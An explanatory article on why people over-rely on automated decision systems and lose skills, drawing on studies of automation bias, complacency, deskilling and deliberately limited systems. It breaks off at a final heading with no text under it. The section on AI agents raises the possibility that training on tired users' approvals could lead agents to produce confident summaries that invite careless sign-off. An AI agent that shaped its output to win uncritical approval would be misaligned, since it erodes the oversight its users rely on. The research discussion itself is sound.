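# Human over-reliance on automated decision systems, and deliberate limits placed on those systems to prevent it

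## What over-reliance and deliberate limits are

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about cases such as benefit claims, loan applications, job candidates or medical scans. Public agencies and firms adopt these systems because they are quick and cheap, and often because they make fewer mistakes than the staff who did the work before. But people who work alongside a reliable system tend to check it less over time. They also get less practice at the work themselves, and an organisation can end up with nobody able to decide cases without the software. One response is to explain the system better to its users. A more unusual response is a deliberate limit, which is a restriction that makes the system less helpful than it could be so that people stay attentive or keep their skills.

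Some automated systems make decisions, and others only recommend them. A system that decides closes the case itself, and a person might see the file only if the applicant complains. A system that recommends gives an official a proposed answer, which the official can accept or change. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this second arrangement as common and often preferred by organisations as a way of keeping human control. But if an official accepts every recommendation, the results are the same as if the software had decided alone.

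### How reliance goes wrong

Reliance is a behavior, so an official relies on a system when she acts on its output, whatever she feels about it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust on this basis and notes that people also defer to a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, an official with four hundred files to process may accept the answers of software she distrusts.

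Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when checking it or deciding for oneself would have given a better result. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented; looking the cases up would have exposed them. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that would have served one better than one's own judgement. Psychologists call a general reluctance to use such systems algorithm aversion. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Over-reliance now gets more attention, partly because AI errors tend to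 look plausible, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military decision-making, warns that aversion can do as much harm.

Automation bias, complacency and deskilling are easy to confuse with over-reliance and with each other. A benefits officer can show all of them:

- Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The officer refuses a claim because the software recommends refusal, although a payslip in the file contradicts it. Or she overlooks a change of address because no warning appeared.
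- Complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that has been reliable. After some months of good results the officer stops opening the files. On a day when the system makes no mistakes, her complacency does no visible damage.
- Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work that would have exercised it. The officer opens the file, reads it with care and still cannot see what is wrong. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, likewise count both the veteran who gets worse and the recruit who never learns.

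Researchers distinguish bias from complacency in different ways. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention, and counts both missed problems and wrongly followed advice as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. The same overlooked change of address could therefore be classed as bias in one study and complacency in another, so it helps to check which definitions studies use before comparing their figures.

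### A worked example

In a hypothetical benefits office, a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 950 right. An officer who accepts every decision passes on 50 errors. A second officer reads the files and overturns 70 decisions, correcting 40 of the errors but also reversing 30 decisions that were right. She leaves 40 errors, the 10 she missed and the 30 she introduced. That is ten fewer than her colleague, for much more work. If she had reversed 41 correct decisions instead of 30, she would have left 51 errors, one more than if she had not checked at all.

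Both officers misjudge when to rely on the system, and both misjudgements do harm. But relying on the system is not in itself a mistake. Suppose the second officer, working without the system, would reach a different answer from it on 150 claims. She would be right on the 50 that the system gets wrong, and wrong on 100 that it gets right. She would therefore make 100 errors, twice as many as the colleague who never checks.

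| What the officer does | System errors left standing | Sound decisions spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone, ignoring the system | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Overturns 70 decisions, 40 of them wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Overturns 70 decisions, chosen perfectly | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Overturns only the 50 wrong decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues offer a formal measure that fits this case. They define the reliance level γ as the probability that a person adopts the system's answer when it differs from her own:

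γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

Here a is the final decision, y_AI is the system's answer and y_H is the person's own. The measure excludes cases where the two answers agree, because we can't tell from them whom the person followed. The appropriate level of reliance is what an ideally rational decision-maker would have with the same file and the same two answers. A person over-relies above that level and under-relies below it. If the files contain enough for an ideal reader to spot every error, the ideal officer sides with the system in 100 of the 150 disagreements, a γ of about 0.67. The real officer sided with it in 80, a γ of about 0.53. On balance she under-relies, even though a quarter of her remaining errors come from accepting bad advice.

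Their framework then splits her shortfall into two parts. An ideal officer who had to overturn 70 decisions would still wrongly overturn 20 correct ones, and these 20 errors are the loss from overturning too many. The real officer makes 40 errors, and the additional 20 are the loss from overturning the wrong ones. Telling people how accurate a system is may correct a mistaken general impression of it. If they have trouble telling good advice from bad in individual cases, they may need better incentives or displays, or a forcing function, which is an interface feature that makes the user think before seeing or accepting the system's answer. Simply urging this officer to defer more often would not help her. If she overturned 50 decisions and was still right four times in seven, she would make about 43 errors instead of 40.

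A person's involvement can make the outcome worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who combines her own view with a system's but forgets that both rest partly on the same information. Once the system is capable enough, it does better alone than with her help. This result depends on her mistake, because in the model a person who weighed the two sources correctly would always improve on the system's result.

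Experiments measure over-reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. About ten counted every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance. Another ten recorded the person's own answer first and looked only at cases where it differed from the system's. The second method seems fairer because it does not count people who would have made the same mistake unaided. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so the results may not apply to experienced officials or doctors.

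### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why a system that works well can leave people unfit for the tasks they still have to do. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore has to handle the rare, hard cases without the practice that routine work would provide.

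Bainbridge argued that routine manual work also kept operators in practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct the mistake. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again, yet has to take over when something has already gone wrong and controlling the plant takes more than ordinary skill. Operators' knowledge of the process suffers too, since people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

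Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this. Vigilance experiments had also found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. A deeper problem is that if a firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear by what standard a human could judge the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called judging them "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

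Most of this also applies to an office. If software settles the simple claims, officers mainly see files with contradictory documents and unusual households, and recruits must handle these without ever having settled a simple claim. The point about time pressure applies less well, since a benefits officer can usually spend an afternoon on a difficult file. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) apply the argument to AI assistants in general and expect the same problems with vigilance, taking over and fading skills. Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and cases she knew, and did not measure skill loss in her paper, but her argument has held up well. After retiring from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, Strauch (2017) traced her ironies through later accidents in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These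 Years* and found them unresolved.

### The kinds of deliberate limit

Bainbridge herself suggested some deliberate limits. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She also thought where people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

Current proposals fall into five kinds. A designer can lower a system's accuracy by deliberately adding noise to its output so that it informs the user less (garbling), or by following a rule that limits how precise its recommendations may be (an accuracy cap). An interface can delay or withhold the answer, for instance by asking users to decide before they see it. A manager can give people a task the system could do (a returned task) to keep them in practice. A supervisor can insert a known false item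 (a planted error) into the work to test whether anyone notices. And a law can require a human decision, or at least human review, in which a person must examine the automated decision and can change it.

These limits can also make people rely on a system too little. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Planting errors can also reduce trust if staff blame the system for them. Sellen and Horvitz mention that flight trainers routinely inject faults, but the trainers do this in simulators, where a missed fault hurts nobody.

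Not every remedy for over-reliance is a deliberate limit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts the remedies for decision-support tools into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand the system and its reliability. Explanations and confidence scores belong to the second group, and they give the user extra information without withholding anything.

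Deliberate limits also differ from limits meant to prevent misuse. In discussions of AI policy, "misuse" usually means using a system to do harm, as when a fraudster has it forge documents, but in a 1997 paper Parasuraman and Riley used the word for over-reliance itself and "disuse" for the neglect of automation. Blocking the forgery protects other people from the user, whereas a deliberate limit restricts an honest user who would be better served, at that moment, by the full answer. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the restriction would still have a point if every user meant well. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, requiring a second signature on large payments deters theft and also keeps a second person familiar with the accounts.

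### Why keep people competent at all

Deliberate limits have drawbacks from the first day. If the benefits office lowered its system's accuracy from 950 correct decisions in 1,000 to 930, the system would make 20 more errors in every 1,000 decisions, and the office would have to hope that more attentive officers caught at least that many more than before. The case for accepting such drawbacks rests on three reasons for keeping people competent, which support different measures.

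One reason is to catch errors in individual cases. This reason is stronger when the system makes more errors and when people are better at finding them. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, an officer who corrects the one error but wrongly overturns 30 correct decisions does far more harm than good.

A separate reason for limits is to help an office cope when the system fails. An outage, a supplier's bankruptcy or a kind of claim that the software has never processed can force staff to decide claims by hand. The system's high accuracy on ordinary days does not help then, and may have made matters worse by leaving staff with no cases to practise on. The office needs enough people who can take over the ordinary work at short notice, but they do not have to check every file in the meantime.

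People must also be able to judge what the system does and to change it. Bainbridge quotes earlier researchers who held that even highly automated systems need human beings for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". A benefits system can apply its rules correctly when the rules are unfair or out of date, and only someone who understands the claims can see this. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow and broad deskilling. Narrow deskilling, such as getting slower at mental arithmetic after relying on a dependable calculator, does little harm because the skill is self-contained. A broad loss, such as a decline in critical reasoning, would weaken people's ability to assess information in general, including the system's output.

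## How people stop checking a system that is usually right

People can catch a system's errors only while they are looking for them, and they have less reason to look when the system is usually right. A benefits officer who is new to the software reads each file before she accepts a decision. Nearly all the decisions are correct, so she starts to trust the software, reads faster, and shifts her attention to returning phone calls and answering appeals. One day the software refuses a claim that it should have paid, and she confirms the refusal without opening the file. If the claimant does not appeal, she never learns of the mistake. She takes the refusal for another correct decision, which makes her a little less likely to open the next file.

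Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this sequence one at a time. The evidence is good for the shift of attention and the effect of missing feedback, but weaker for the idea that trust has to build slowly, because some people trust a system from the start.

### Experiments with flight simulators

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated monitor checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The monitor missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the monitor detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes,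 participants with the constant monitor caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants with the changing one.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and changes in the monitor's reliability made no difference. So it seems that people neglect a system mainly when they have something else to do. The role of accuracy is less clear. Some of the people with a constant monitor had a steadily poor one, which suggests that a system does not have to be very good for people to stop watching it, as long as it is predictable. (Dell'Acqua's later experiment with recruiters, which a section below describes, varied accuracy itself.)

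*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, covers both forms of automation bias: omission errors, in which people miss what the system did not flag, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong instruction. In one experiment, 80 students steered a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the symbol passed a marker. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

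Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Even so, they did better overall:

| What the aid did | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
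| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on events where it failed. (The "about 6" is the total minus the other rows.) If every event matters equally, the aid helped overall. But if an error on an event where the aid failed does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without it.

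A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or training students that they must verify every instruction. When trainers explained the two kinds of error, students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Perhaps it is easier to doubt a message on the screen than to notice that one is missing.

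The participants were students doing a simple task, and the aid failed on 12 events in 100. Professionals often use more reliable systems, so the rates may not apply to them.

### The role of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describes how people stop paying attention to a system. Someone with several tasks has to pay less attention to one of them, and a system that has worked well so far is an obvious choice. If nothing bad seems to follow, the habit gets stronger. If the person notices a failure, she watches the system more closely again, at least for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are vulnerable, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent the problem. Skitka's training result is a partial exception.

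Attention can fail even when a person appears to be checking. An officer who accepts a wrong refusal from the software may have skipped the payslip, read it but decided the software was probably right, or looked at it without taking in the figure. Her manager would see the same wrong decision in each case, but requiring her to open every file would help only if she had skipped the payslip.

This account helps to explain an odd result in Skitka's first experiment. The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated only about 81 or 82%, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. This suggests that overrating a system is not the only reason people follow its wrong advice.

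### Wrong answers from language models

A student in Skitka's experiment could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge. Checking a language model's answer usually takes longer, and often there is nothing on the screen to check it against. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to advice that is hard to check. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Depending on the experiment, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

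In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. Across the experiments, people who got this feedback came to accept advice from a helpful model 67% of the time and from an always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The questions were deliberately hard. In an earlier test, 90 students got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing. The participants therefore had little knowledge to check the model against, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. People who can look things up might do better.

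People do not always check a system's answers when they have the chance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with access to an AI system checked facts less when answering medical questions, and did worse. In another study it cites, people researching consumer products with a language-model search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

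The experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggest that trust doesn't have to build up first. People relied heavily on the language models in the early conversations, and did so less only after they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Someone who starts using such an assistant may skip the careful first weeks that the benefits officer went through.

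Experts can also mistake a sign that an answer is good for a check that it is correct. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

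The citations made a large difference when the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions might explain part of the gap. But the physicians who thought a source supported the assistant had looked at the evidence, as a careful reviewer should, and in most of those cases they still ended up with the wrong answer.

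### Approving long chains of agent actions

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running code and sending messages. Some agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this kind of oversight weakens the abilities people need to do it. They draw on other people's research and report no new experiment.

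Mitchell and colleagues begin with a user who wants an agent to finish her task but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent keeps asking for her approval, and after a while she gives it without much thought, which they call "approval fatigue". The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than she can read them. To decide on a single request, she may need to remember what the agent has already done and guess what it will do next. So she looks for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

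A long chain of steps is harder to supervise than a single answer. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. A user who checks one step will almost always find nothing wrong, so she soon has little reason to check the next. Yet about 40% of such tasks will contain at least one wrong step. An early mistake can also affect everything after it, and some actions, such as deleting files or sending money, may be impossible to undo.

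Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems using people's approval. A tired user might approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, they may unintentionally train agents to produce more such summaries, which makes careless approval more likely. The worry is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened in a deployed agent.

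One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while it is already working. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but a user too tired to read a request is unlikely to read a longer explanation of it. A third is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on human preferences also depends on the judgements of tired people.

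The argument is convincing on why approving every step is a poor safeguard, but it is weaker on how often users approve harmful actions. The self-reports that Mitchell and colleagues cite show that developers find the work tedious, but they don't measure how many errors get through. An experiment that put known mistakes into realistic chains of actions would be better evidence.

### When it makes sense not to check

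Some inattention is reasonable. In the hypothetical benefits office, the officer who read all 1,000 files left ten fewer errors than the one who accepted everything. If reading a file takes 15 minutes, she spent 250 hours, or 25 hours for each error avoided. That is a waste if a typical error costs a claimant a few pounds, but may be well worth it if the claimant could lose her home.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model of this choice. A worker can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI system, and if she delegates she decides how much effort *s* to put into checking. The net benefit of checking is:

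Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here 1 − p_a is the system's error rate, and φ(s) is the chance that a worker who puts effort *s* into checking detects an error. The expression in square brackets is her gain from detecting one. She then redoes the task, at a cost of C_w, and gets it right with probability p_w. If she succeeds, she earns the reward b and avoids the penalty ℓ. The last term, C_v(s), is the cost of checking. As the system improves, 1 − p_a shrinks and the same effort catches fewer errors, so a rational worker checks less.

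A worker's employer may have more to lose than she does. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution gives her effort only 30% of the weight she gives it. She therefore stops checking sooner than the institution would like, even though she is acting correctly in her own interest. In the model, a slight difference in a worker's ability to find errors can move her from checking the system's work to accepting all of it. For some workers, a more accurate system leads to worse results for the institution because they delegate too much to it. Huang and colleagues derive these results from assumptions about rational workers, so the results show that over-reliance could happen without any psychological bias, but not how common that is.

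Inattention is a mistake when the person would check more if she knew the real error rate and consequences. The benefits officer may underestimate the error rate because nobody tells her about the errors she missed. She may also carry over a habit from simple claims to complicated ones, where the software does worse.

Skitka's students seem to have made a mistake of this kind. Students with the aid steered no better than the others, and they rated the task as equally difficult and their effort as equally great. They did respond correctly to more events overall, but it is hard to see what they gained by not glancing at a gauge before they followed an instruction.

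A manager would treat the two cases differently. If a worker skips checks because she gains little from them, the manager can give her more time or reward her for finding errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people over-rely less when checking is more worthwhile. If a worker wrongly thinks she is checking well, a reward may not help much, and she may need feedback on her past decisions or an interface that makes her think first.

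### When people ignore good advice

People also often reject correct advice from an automated system. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered exam-style questions with an assistant's help. When the physicians were wrong and the assistant was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and did not in the other 61. They gave up a correct answer for the assistant's wrong one 17 times, so they made more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. The published counts also imply that the assistant alone would have been right in about 87.5% of cases, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it.

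About a third of the time, participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues similarly turned down a model that was always right, even though they got feedback after every conversation.

How people treat a system seems to depend heavily on whether they can see its mistakes. They often can't see the errors it misses, but they do see its false alarms, which often lead people to neglect a system. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a system flags 9 of them along with 5% of the honest claims. The office receives about 50 false alarms and 9 true ones. An officer who investigates them all will find that most were a waste of time, and she may start dismissing warnings because the system looks unreliable to her, even though it detects 90% of the fraud.

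It also matters whether people have formed their own view first. The physicians had already committed to an answer, and so had the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Skitka's students had not, and they usually followed the aid's recommendation. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were so different.

The same person can accept bad advice and reject good advice within an hour. When the assistant was right and the physicians were wrong, they took its advice in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. A general warning to be sceptical might have saved some of the 17 correct answers that the physicians gave up, but it would probably also have led them to reject more than 61 correct suggestions.

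## How skills decline when a system does the work

A benefits officer who has stopped opening files can start again when her manager asks her to, but after two years without deciding a claim herself, she may no longer know what to look for.

Lack of practice can lead to three kinds of loss. An officer who used to calculate household incomes by hand forgets the exceptions, and a recruit who joined after the software arrived never learns them. Either may also be unable to judge other people's work, or the software's. An officer needs some idea of what a figure should be to see that it is wrong, and she gets that mainly by calculating such figures herself and learning from her mistakes.

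A person can lose one of these abilities without losing the others. Someone who has forgotten long division, for example, may still notice that an answer is ten times too large. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the fading of a skill, "never-skilling" for the failure to acquire one, and "mis-skilling" for acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. It also cites the case of a trainee doctor who struggled to explain the reasoning behind a flawless AI-generated note.

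### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that an established skill can decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The system ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at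 each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

Before the introduction, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

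The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, so something else that changed between autumn and winter might explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Doctors found advanced adenomas, which matter most for the patient, at almost the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate fall.

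Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The later period included 734 colonoscopies with AI and 648 without, so the doctors still worked unaided almost half the time. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months under those conditions. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marker. In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise the automated part of a task less and focus on other parts. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors cite research suggesting that AI reduces how actively doctors search the image. They also describe the study as designed to generate hypotheses, and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

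A later trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without a detection system, then with one, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the system, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the system than before.

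The trial does not settle the matter either. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The system did not help them while it was on, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did their last colonoscopies in the trial about 17 months after their first, and might have improved more in that time without AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". On balance, the Polish result is a reason to measure unaided performance, but it is too uncertain to estimate how fast doctors lose skill.

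### Experiments that take the help away

Random assignment removes many of these doubts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?" After 5 to 12 problems, depending on the experiment, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

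| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The researchers excluded 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened participants with a test before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked solutions and removed it at the same point as the AI. The gap in correct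 answers shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Most of the loss in the second experiment was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications. The groups had done about equally well beforehand. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start.

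Ten minutes with an assistant cannot make an adult forget fractions. People in the comparison group had just practised on 11 or 12 similar problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so part of the gap comes from that practice. The rest may come from reduced effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Professionals also have more reason to persist than participants paid a flat fee.

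In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid people for correct answers on a task that was new to most of them. Participants used five clues to arrange six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could give up 0.1 or 0.18 points to reveal the correct position of a randomly chosen object, and a solved puzzle earned one point. The researchers analysed results from 124 people.

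All three groups improved. Correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is what we would expect if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level). At the end the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

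Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working before they asked for help. People who worked longer on their own gained more skill, and once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. Independent effort may build skill, or persistent people may both work longer and learn more. When the researchers predicted final performance from performance in the middle phase, they overestimated the people who had used help and underestimated those who had not. A manager who sees only assisted work could also overestimate people's skill.

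### Skills that never form

Students and trainees have more to lose than people who already know how to do the work. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a school experiment in which students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without it, but then 17% worse on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this loss (a section below discusses such tutors). *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao, 2025) points out that GPT-4 got about half the practice problems wrong, and that its errors lowered students' practice marks but not their exam marks. If the students had been learning from its answers, the wrong answers should have lowered their exam marks too, so they were probably just copying.

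Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the other group averaged 67%. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) notes that participants in the AI group who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the assistant write or debug the code scored far lower. As in the fractions experiment, participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not prove that explanations are harmless.

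The quiz tested reading code, debugging it and understanding concepts. Programmers need these skills to supervise an assistant that writes code, so the people who relied on the assistant most were also becoming the least able to check its work. Research that Tsim and colleagues cite found that as people rely more on AI, they get worse at detecting its errors but become no less confident. An officer in that position would not ask for training because she would not know she needed it.

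Gao's own contribution is a model in which students learn less without making any mistake. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1. A student with ability *a* can solve every problem up to that difficulty, and an AI system can solve problems up to difficulty *d*, each with probability *p*. If the student knows less than the system, together they can expect to solve this share of the problems:

a + p(d − a)

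Suppose the system correctly solves 90% of problems up to difficulty *d*, the limit of its range. A student who learns to solve one of these problems herself benefits only in the 10% of cases where the system would have failed. She gets the full benefit of learning to solve problems beyond *d*, but she has to learn everything below it first. Students who find learning hard therefore stop well short of the system's level, while those who find it easy go past it, and few end up just above it. If the system becomes more accurate, weaker students learn even less. This result can reverse if AI makes difficult material much easier to learn, and the model leaves out any reason to learn other than solving problems.

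### An accounting firm without its software

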